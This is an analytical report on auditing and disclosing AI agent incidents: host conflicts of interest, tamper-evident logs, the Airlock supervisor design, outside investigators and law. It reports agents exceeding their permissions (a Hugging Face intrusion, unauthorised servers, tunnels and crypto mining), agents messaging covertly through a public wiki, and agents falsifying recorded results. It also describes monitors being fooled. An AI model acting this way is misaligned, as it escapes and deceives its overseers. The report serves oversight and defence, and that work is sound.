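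OpenAI runs the sandboxes for customers of the cloud version of Codex, and Anthropic runs similar environments for Claude Code. Customers can check some of the developer's records against another company's logs, such as AWS's entry for a bucket that the agent creates in the customer's account. But if a Codex agent contacts a stranger's website from the sandbox, the customer depends on OpenAI to record and report the connection.

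When a developer runs agents on its own research cluster, there is no customer, so nobody outside the company has a contractual right to the logs. OpenAI decided which workloads on its cluster could reach the internet, and it turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the tests would measure the models' full abilities. Its monitoring tools sent alerts to its own staff. Outsiders such as Hugging Face had only the traces that agents left in their own systems. OpenAI's cloud provider may also hold a record of the public load balancers that agents created on 19 July, but it had no obvious way to know they were unauthorised.

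A conflict of interest can arise when a cloud company has invested in the developer whose model it hosts. With Claude on Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon holds both the conversation and the account's audit log. Having two companies involved ought to reduce the conflict, but Amazon owns part of Anthropic, Claude's developer.

| Arrangement | Records the host holds | Records others could compare | Main secondary interests |
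|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company running its own model | The conversation and the audit log | The customer's own transcript and software logs | Sales of the model and the cloud |
| Developer hosting agents for customers | The transcript, commands and sandbox traffic | Logs from the customer's cloud account and code repository | Sales of the agent |
| Developer's own research cluster | Nearly everything | Traces in outsiders' systems | Release dates, reputation, legal risk |
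| Cloud company with a stake in the developer | The conversation and the audit log | The customer's own transcript and whatever the developer receives | The stake, the developer's cloud spending, and rivalry |

The third column omits a customer's exported copy of the audit log because the host wrote the log. The copy would reveal changes made to the log after the export, but not events that the host never recorded.

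### What the investors own

The most detailed public study of these investments is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. It covers three partnerships. According to public reports and company statements, by January 2025 Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion, respectively, in Anthropic.

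FTC staff found that the cloud companies' investments gave them shares in the developers, some rights to the developers' revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services, which FTC staff call "circular spending". The cloud companies could also see confidential information about the developers' models, finances and customers' usage.

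These findings are almost two years old, and the sums have since grown. In October 2025, Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That commitment is about 18 times what Microsoft had invested by January 2025.

If Amazon publicised a series of cases in which agents running Claude on Bedrock deleted customers' databases for no good reason, the publicity could reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic and Anthropic's spending on Amazon's cloud. But as the FTC pointed out when it released the study, each of the three cloud companies also develops its own models, so Amazon might gain customers for its models by making Claude look unreliable. An outsider can't assume that these opposing interests cancel out.

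The FTC study is good evidence that the cloud companies have these interests, but not that any of them has altered a log or kept quiet to protect a partner. The study was about competition, and staff didn't examine how the companies handle incidents. They also wrote that not every term applies to every partnership, and they anonymised or combined some details to protect trade secrets. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed with only part of the staff report, and a second commissioner joined the statement.

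### The argument against relying on a host's silence

If a host has published no incidents, a customer might conclude that there weren't any. The case against drawing that conclusion runs as follows:

1. The host decides what to record and which events count as incidents.
2. The host bears much of the cost of finding an incident.
3. Outsiders usually can't tell when the host has left something out.
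4. So the host's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened.

OpenAI's agents used a public wiki as a message board, and the company's response supports the claim that hosts decide what counts as an incident worth disclosing. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months to DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. The company then called it an instance of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

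OpenAI had described this kind of behaviour in its August post, which reported "rare cases" in which agents in training had communicated through side channels, often after one of them left a note in an external system. The post illustrated this with a hypothetical web address. Stan (2026), in *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, argues that OpenAI was publishing categories of risk while withholding specific incidents. "Rare" may fairly describe a small share of an enormous number of training episodes, but nobody reading it would have guessed that it included 15,000 edits to a stranger's website. The site's moderators, who began deleting the agents' pages in June, needed to be told about the specific incident.

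The label a company chooses for an event can also affect what it does next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents" among the sources for its risk assessments. An event that fits neither term can still be included through another source, such as monitoring after release, but its inclusion is less certain. OpenAI has a point about the missing standard, since The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* concludes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into any of the EU's categories for serious incidents either.

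Finding an incident can delay a developer's own work. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model that had driven it and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. These precautions were sensible, but they slowed the company down while its competitors carried on. A manager who expects such a delay has a reason to hope that an odd alert turns out to be nothing.

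Outsiders discovered the wiki activity only because the site was public. Stan reports that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found it in late August while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. That kind of search could not have found the message board in OpenAI's package store.

### What silence is worth in numbers

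A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of selective publication. Suppose 1,000 hosts each run a research cluster for a year, and 200 of the clusters have a serious incident. Before a host reports anything, the chance that its cluster had an incident is 20%. Hosts detect 80% of incidents, so 160 of the 200 affected hosts find theirs.

If all 160 publish, the silent hosts are the 40 that missed their incidents and the 800 that had none. The chance that a silent host had an incident is

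40 / (40 + 800) ≈ 4.8%

If only half of the 160 publish, another 80 hosts stay silent, and the chance becomes

120 / (120 + 800) ≈ 13%

In general, if *p* is the chance of an incident, *d* the chance that the host detects it and *r* the chance that the host publishes what it detects, then

P(incident, given silence) = *p*(1 − *dr*) / [*p*(1 − *dr*) + 1 − *p*]

| Share of detected incidents that hosts publish | Chance that a silent host had one |
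|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 13.0% |
| 25% | 16.7% |
| 0% | 20.0% |

In the last row, silence carries no information, and the customer is left with the 20% estimate it started with.

The detection and publication rates appear in the formula only as their product, *dr*. A host that detects 80% of incidents and publishes half of them therefore gives outsiders the same assurance as one that detects 40% and publishes them all, even though the first is hiding incidents and the second may be honest but have a small monitoring budget. An outsider who sees only published incidents can't distinguish the two, so even proof that a company conceals nothing wouldn't show how hard it looks for incidents.

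The formula also doesn't account for delays in disclosure. The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic announced in July took place in April, and according to Reuters, OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the public did. Because of such delays, a developer's silence about last month should count for less than its silence about last year.

### What can be said for the host

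Hosts have much better data than anyone else. Only OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning during the attack on Hugging Face, and it needed its own records to match the stolen credentials with the intrusion. With the invented figures, this advantage can outweigh a host's concealment. Suppose an outside group with no conflict of interest publishes everything it finds but detects only 30% of incidents. If it reports nothing, the chance of an incident is still 14.9%, compared with 13% when a host that conceals half of what it detects reports nothing. An outsider has to detect at least 40% of incidents to do as well as that host.

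It would be a mistake to ignore a host's findings because of its conflict of interest, since the host has the best data. But the host doesn't have to make the final judgment about what the data mean. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders misjudged facts they already had, and someone with no stake in the evaluation could have judged those facts instead.

A second reply is that concealment is dangerous for the company. The wiki episode became a much bigger story because OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. Nolan reports that two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them said it had refused to answer. The Next Web reports that 15 states had demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face hack be kept and that California's attorney general was reportedly investigating it.

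These penalties apply only if somebody finds out. Suppose publishing an incident would cost a company $10 million in delays and lost business, while getting caught hiding it would cost $50 million. A company that cared only about money would do better on average by hiding any incident with less than a 20% chance of being discovered. The deterrent should therefore work well for incidents on a public website or in another company's systems, but poorly for those that never leave the developer's cluster. It also didn't prevent the silence about the wiki, even though the evidence was on a public page.

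Legal duties could make concealment riskier, but according to Nolan, no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like these. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but did not say when. Such reports go to the authorities rather than the public.

The best argument for trusting hosts is that they have repeatedly disclosed their own failures. Anthropic published its own incidents and later corrected its account in a way that made its model look worse. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety issues inside the company, which could help prevent failures like the one in May, when what one team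 saw never reached the right leaders.

Disclosures like these rule out the bottom row of the table, but they don't show which of the other rows is right. Six published reports could be all of OpenAI's notable cases or a small selection, because the framework is voluntary and OpenAI decides what to include. The circumstances of a disclosure can help a little. When OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Hugging Face had already published its own notice and, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI deserves credit for telling Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but silence would have been very risky by then. Anthropic's July disclosure is better evidence of willingness to publish, because neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything.

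The evidence of bad faith is thin. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so, but this doesn't fully address the claim about executives. The Nightingale researchers also noticed that the agents' edits stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI had been to the site. They took this as a sign that the company had found the activity and shut it down. If they are right, OpenAI stopped the agents but didn't tell anyone about them.

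### ROME and its own group's firewall

ROME's developers belong to the same corporate group as Alibaba Cloud, whose firewall flagged the agent's tunnel and cryptocurrency mining. Both sides can cite the case when arguing over whether this arrangement creates a conflict of interest.

People who trust companies to monitor themselves can cite *Let It Flow* as a case where this worked. The paper reports that the first sign of trouble came from ordinary production security rather than the training curves, and that the team met urgently early one morning in response to the alerts. The developers then disclosed the episode, although they believed it had exposed them to legal and reputational risk. There is no sign that a victim or a journalist forced them to.

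Sceptics can reply that everything known about the case comes from one corporate group. The developers say they gathered the logs from their whole dataset and analysed them statistically. They published three broad categories of unsafe behaviour, but not how often each occurred. They also used the story in their paper to introduce the safety training data they went on to build. An equally bad incident that didn't lead to research might never have been published.

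The firewall's position within the group seems to explain both the success and its limits. The firewall applied general security rules to traffic regardless of what the training team wanted from the run, so detection was partly independent of the people with the most to lose. However, the developers still decided what to publish.

### The log that Microsoft sold separately

The clearest precedent for a host controlling the crucial log is a breach of Microsoft's hosted email that involved no AI agents. In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to produce its own access tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account. The Board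 was a US government panel with members from public bodies and private companies.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion on 15 and 16 June, using a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. The department's security team had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the programs opening its mailboxes with a baseline of normal activity. The team investigated the new alerts even though the rule had raised false alarms before and they rated these alerts as only moderately serious. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the department.

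The State Department had the log because it paid for Microsoft's premium licence. Few if any of the other victims did. When Microsoft turned on the extra logging for them after the intrusion, they could see activity only from that point on, because Microsoft had never collected the earlier entries for customers without the licence. The Commerce Department heard from Microsoft that intruders had taken its data on 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft later supplied showed the first access on 6 June. Commerce also asked for the internal logs behind Microsoft's findings but received only part of what it requested. British investigators couldn't check Microsoft's claims about earlier activity, because the British victims didn't have the premium log either.

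Microsoft thus earned money from a log that customers needed to discover failures in Microsoft's own service. The premium price may have had an innocent reason, since the log is very large and the Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. But investigators from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, concluded that the intruders couldn't have avoided leaving entries in it. The evidence would have existed for most customers if Microsoft had switched the log on.

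Microsoft's public account is a better example of a conflict of interest affecting a judgement. On 6 September 2023 the company wrote that the intruders had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but corrected the public statement only on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause couldn't properly assess their own risk. Correcting the statement required Microsoft to admit that it didn't know how it had lost the key.

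The Board mostly criticized Microsoft for a "cascade" of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture, which is closer to incompetence than to dishonesty. It didn't accuse the company of lying, and thanked it for its full cooperation. The review also supports the argument that hosts have the best data, since only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and the FBI described its help as critically important.

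In July 2023 Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers many of the premium log entries, including detailed records of email access, at no extra charge, and would keep their logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. The Board recommended that all cloud companies include a minimum standard of audit logging in their services without charging extra. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reports significant efforts by Microsoft to replace outdated systems and describes its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. Joyce sat on the Board, so the praise comes from one of Microsoft's critics, but Joyce was writing only a few weeks after the review. In May 2024 analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2024) were still advising customers to ask for complete access to their log data without having to buy premium products.

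A company that rents agents from their developer should likewise ask for records before anything goes wrong. After the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft could not provide log entries it hadn't collected. For a hosted agent, the customer should request the full transcript, the commands and the sandbox's outbound connections, with copies sent to its own storage while the agent is working.

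## Checks that do not depend on the company being checked

A customer that receives copies of an agent's records while the agent is working doesn't have to rely on the host's later account, but it still has to trust that the host wrote the records truthfully. Every check on a developer or host moves some trust to another party, such as a chip maker, an outside investigator or a stranger who runs a website. The check is worth having if that party has less to gain than the developer or host from staying silent about a problem.

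### Records kept somewhere else

The simplest independent record is an exported log, which the cloud provider delivers to storage run by another company. It has the same gaps as the original, so it shows new buckets but usually not uploads. If an entry later disappears from the provider's copy, the customer can show its own copy. But an outsider comparing the two can't tell which party changed its log.

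A public append-only log can settle that dispute, because anyone can add to it but nobody can change what is already there. The company can keep its own entries private and publish one short value computed from all of them with a hash tree.

Suppose the test web service's log has four entries: the first bucket, the second bucket, the long-term key and the public address. Real hashes are very long numbers, so this example uses 12, 41, 30 and 72 as the entries' hashes. It combines a left value *x* with a right value *y* by taking the remainder when 3*x* + 5*y* is divided by 97.

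```text
                    63
             /              \
           47                62
         /    \            /    \
       12      41        30      72
     first   second     long-   public
     bucket  bucket   term key  address
```

The first pair gives 36 + 205 = 241, which leaves a remainder of 47. The second pair gives 62, and combining 47 with 62 gives 63, the root of the tree. The company publishes the root, along with the number of entries and the time.

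Suppose someone deletes the entry for the second bucket. The remaining values are 12, 30 and 72. The first two combine to give 89, and 89 combines with 72 to give a root of 45. The published root was 63, so the log has changed since publication.

The company can also use the tree to prove that one entry was in the log without revealing the others. To prove that the log included the second bucket, the company shows its entry and the values 12 and 62. Anyone can then recompute 47 and 63. A proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 such values, because each step up the tree halves the number left to combine. With numbers this small, a forger could easily invent an entry that gives the same root, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function.

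AWS's signed digests let customers detect deleted logs, but AWS holds the signing key, so it could alter the logs and sign new digests. If an outside log stores the root, a hash that covers every entry so far, even the cloud provider can't rewrite those entries unnoticed. The customer then has to trust the outside log's operator not to show different roots to different people, so several independent parties should keep copies of the roots and compare them.

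Publishing a 32-byte root every hour takes only about 280 kilobytes a year. A root on its own reveals almost nothing about the company's work, although the company should add a random value to each entry so that nobody can test guesses against the hashes. Exporting the full log is a bigger privacy risk, because a second company then holds employees' names, network addresses and the names of confidential projects.

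Both methods are most useful where the host has plenty of records and a reason to tidy them up later.

### A protected machine between the agent and the network

A log is more trustworthy if neither the agent nor the host's operating system can interfere with the program writing it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for this that uses confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host's operating system and from other virtual machines.

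The agent runs in one confidential machine, and a supervisor runs in another, the Airlock machine. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk of its own. Instead, it has one channel for network connections and one for files, both leading to the Airlock machine. When the agent asks to contact a website, the supervisor checks the destination and type of request against the user's policy, then opens the connection itself. The agent holds only fake credentials. The supervisor swaps in the real ones for approved requests, so an agent that takes over its own machine still can't read them there.

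The Airlock machine also keeps a ledger, which records:

- each policy in force, with its hash
- decisions about the agent's file requests
- each new connection the agent opens
- each connection and name lookup that leaves the Airlock machine

It links these records by hash and sends them in batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service that Microsoft runs. A new encrypted web connection opens only after the ledger has received its record. Other records can arrive a few seconds late, so an attacker who took over the Airlock machine could destroy the most recent ones but could not rewrite older ones.

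An outsider can check which software wrote the ledger. The processor's firmware issues a signed statement of the software the Airlock machine started with, and the ledger's first record contains that statement. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use this proof to confirm that a request came from an agent under a known policy. A code registry could ask for the same proof before accepting a package.

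This is strong evidence about outbound channels. The supervisor would have refused ROME's tunnel unless the policy permitted the destination, in which case it would have recorded the tunnel. The evidence about created resources is weaker, because the ledger would contain a connection to AWS but not necessarily the request to create a bucket. An investigator would still need the cloud's audit log. The design also doesn't cover misuse of permitted services. OpenAI's package store was one, so Airlock would have passed the agents' traffic to it unless the policy blocked that type of request.

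The measured costs are modest for agents that spend most of their time waiting for a model. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each:

| Setup | Average time per task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary supervisor in the same machine as the agent | 85.7 seconds |
| Airlock without the ledger | 91.4 seconds |
| Airlock with the ledger | 95.0 seconds |

The full design therefore added about 11%. Most of the ledger's share came from a 259-millisecond wait at each new encrypted connection, and a task opened about 15 connections. Even without the ledger, work on the machine itself, excluding the model and remote tools, took 33% longer. Large transfers between the two machines slowed the most, with throughput 51–70% below that of an ordinary connection inside one machine, which would noticeably delay an agent that moves big datasets.

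These figures come from a small development board that imitates the protection in software, because no commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available. The tests measured speed, and the argument that the design is secure is based on how it works. Nobody has yet reported testing it against a highly capable agent.

Airlock removes the need to trust the host's operating system, but requires trust in the processor, its firmware, the supervisor's code and the ledger service. Four of the eight researchers work at Microsoft, which runs that service and owns part of OpenAI. If OpenAI used Airlock in this form, outsiders would be relying on one of its investors to keep the evidence, so a ledger run by an unrelated organisation would be better. Secrecy also matters, because the ledger receives the records themselves, including file operations and the places the agent contacted, as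 well as their hashes.

### The six days at OpenAI

People still have to interpret the evidence that machines preserve. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI let in three investigators, Greenblatt from the AI safety group Redwood Research and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR. The plan was for two days on site, but after the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had built the datasets and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

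OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. This let them study one outbound channel in detail, including who used it and why. They could say much less about created resources. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt says it excluded, among other things, the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. As a result, no outside report covers the administrator accounts and public load balancers of 19 July.

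OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also agreed with OpenAI on how to describe the redactions, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

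Those credits were necessary because three people couldn't read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". They also knew that a small part of the relevant activity was missing from their data.

Agents had also falsified some recorded results in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the cases the investigators saw were small and easy to spot. The investigators saw no successful change to the original logs behind the transcripts for 7–13 July. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) concludes that companies should protect the systems that record agents' actions as carefully as any other critical security system. Otherwise, an honest investigator could read a false record that the company also believes.

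If OpenAI had published a hash tree root and a count for each day's transcripts in July, the investigators could have confirmed in August that the transcripts they received were unchanged. They could also have worked out how many they had not received. OpenAI would have revealed only how many transcripts it produces, which it may regard as commercially sensitive.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would investigate its four incidents. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the incident period, and allowed employees to share confidential information. It ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

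Anthropic came across the fourth incident while assembling transcripts for METR, before METR had published anything. Having to give complete records to an outsider can evidently make a company examine them more closely, even if the outsider never finds a fault.

METR doesn't seem to have published a result. Its *Updates* listed no report on the four incidents in late November, but that list also omits the August report on OpenAI, so it isn't conclusive.

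METR has separately reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, on terms that have changed quickly:

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October review, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact any part; made no redactions |
| November review, on automated research | The internal report and extensive other private data | Could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
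| Embedded team, announced in October | Company laptops, offices and internal tools | No veto; can require redactions in narrow categories |

The October review is more relevant to monitoring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples the company had left out of the public version.

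That last finding is a good argument for outside access, because a reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. But the review was lightweight, and the reviewers saw no logs, so they could not have found an unauthorised server if Anthropic's internal report had omitted it.

A month later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR can evidently publicly disagree with a company that controls its access.

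Six METR employees now have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs among the permitted redactions. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is better than a veto because readers learn that something is missing and what an informed outsider thinks of the omission.

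A defender may learn more from METR's tests of monitoring systems than from its reviews. In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. With such tests, no one has to rely on the developer's estimate of how well its monitor works.

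### Whether the investigators are independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

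The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because the need to keep companies cooperative can soften a report even when nobody acts badly. METR has acknowledged that it needs good relations with companies. The investigators at OpenAI wrote that they knew they might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions.

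Evaluators' financial ties to the company create a similar problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is nevertheless paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no fee for its assessments and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so losing a company's goodwill would probably harm it less than it would harm a firm that depends on contracts for income.

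There is also little agreement about what to check. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of auditing when nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access needs to come with expertise and repeatable tests. This is less of an obstacle when checking created resources, because an investigator can count the servers in an account and compare them with the approved ones without knowing why the model created any of them.

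Giving outside teams access to a developer's logs also creates a security risk, because the logs could leak from any of those teams. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Companies and registries that receive what agents make

Of all outsiders, the organizations that receive what an agent sends have the least reason to protect its developer. They also see what the agent sent instead of its explanation. Anthropic tested new monitors that read its models' reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because they judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. PyPI's security systems caught the package involved in the incident without access to the reasoning.

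The comparison suggests that a check based on different evidence is less likely to make the same mistake as the first. It doesn't prove that outsiders are better at detection in general, because other Anthropic systems did better, including ones that block actions as they happen.

However, receivers don't always notice, as with the victims that Anthropic contacted in July. Each receiver also sees only part of what happened. PyPI, for example, could recognise a bad package but not the email account behind it. Combining what they see requires companies to share details of break-ins with competitors and strangers. Those details can include customers' data and unpatched weaknesses, and a small registry may have nobody with the time to share them.

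### What open-source intelligence can see

Open-source intelligence is the study of information that anybody can obtain, such as public websites, company filings and records of web addresses. Bollinger and colleagues set out in June 2026 how it could help detect agents outside human control. They rated 12 kinds of trace, and these five bear most directly on created resources and outbound channels:

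| Trace | How feasible it is to watch | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected outside connections, or an agent copying itself to other machines | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Transcripts that users post of agents misbehaving | High | High |
| Public code repositories and leaked keys | High | Medium |
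| Activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

The trace in the first row is the most relevant and the hardest for outsiders to watch. Bollinger and colleagues propose looking for it in public records of domain names, certificates and hosting. These records might reveal a new public website that an agent set up, but they would not show a private bucket or a long-term key. The paper describes agents that a company runs in its own cloud environment as almost entirely opaque to an outside observer.

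The paper favours traffic to model providers over other signals, on the grounds that an agent has to contact a model for every step and few companies run the best models. The executive summary claims that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own statement that cloud providers and model vendors are the ones who can see it. The signal would also have been little use against OpenAI's research agents, because OpenAI ran the models itself. Monitoring the traffic more widely would mean collecting information about huge numbers of ordinary customers.

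Spending is no easier to spot, because few companies would notice $75 a day on a cloud bill. The paper estimates that a highly active agent might cost about that much, generating five million tokens (the units of text that models produce) a day.

Publicly shared transcripts have produced the most evidence so far. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, examined more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents, about 0.4% of the total, related to scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden aims. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. People post surprising conversations more often than dull ones, so these figures don't measure the rate in ordinary use. They also cover only what users noticed, and a user may never see an extra access key that an agent created.

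Bollinger and colleagues conclude that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They hadn't tested their methods on a confirmed incident, because they knew of none when they wrote. Nightingale's discovery of the wiki two months later supports their general idea that searching the open web is worthwhile. The paper calls for an international monitoring body with long-term funding from outside the industry, and for cloud providers to agree to share data with it. Without those agreements, the body would mostly find agents that post in public.

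### European law

The European Commission has enforcement powers that METR lacks, so it can demand access and information that METR has to request. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (The Next Web, August 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, it can also require documents, appoint independent experts to examine a model, and fine a provider that refuses access or supplies misleading information.

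The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The Next Web, October 2026) notes that some lawyers think a research exemption puts the tests outside the Act.

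The exemption covers research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they never meant their tests to reach the real world. That argument looks weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI also offers it to customers. The model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity Greenblatt and colleagues examined. If the lawyers are right about the rest, the Commission's powers would be weakest on developers' own research clusters, where outsiders have the fewest other sources of evidence.

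The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which both companies have signed, allows five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July, so its deadline would have been 25 July if the duty applied. This deadline gives a company no reason to check whether its model was involved. An unwanted server that harms nobody probably isn't a serious incident.

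### American law

The United States relies more on promises, and none of the steps described here obliges a company to open its logs. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Congress has taken evidence, including *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), for a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September about attacks by AI agents. According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate or at least review the most serious ones.

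California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception also counts if a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in doing so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attempts by OpenAI's agents to alter their transcripts come closer to that category than anything the agents created. The reports are confidential, which protects trade secrets and security details but leaves customers no better informed.

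Rules that make cloud providers identify their customers could help trace a server to a person or company. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not issued a final rule by mid-2025. "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access..." (Morrison Foerster, November 2026) describes a newer export-control rule with a licence requirement for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Operators can hardly comply without identifying their large customers.

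Identity checks would have helped little in the documented incidents. The agents mostly worked in their developers' own systems, in strangers' existing accounts or on free services, and a check on who opened a cloud account can't reveal that an agent is using it. Checking every customer would also create large stores of identity documents for thieves to target. Requiring cloud providers to keep a named contact for each account who can be reached quickly would be more useful, because an outsider who finds an unexplained server would have someone to tell.
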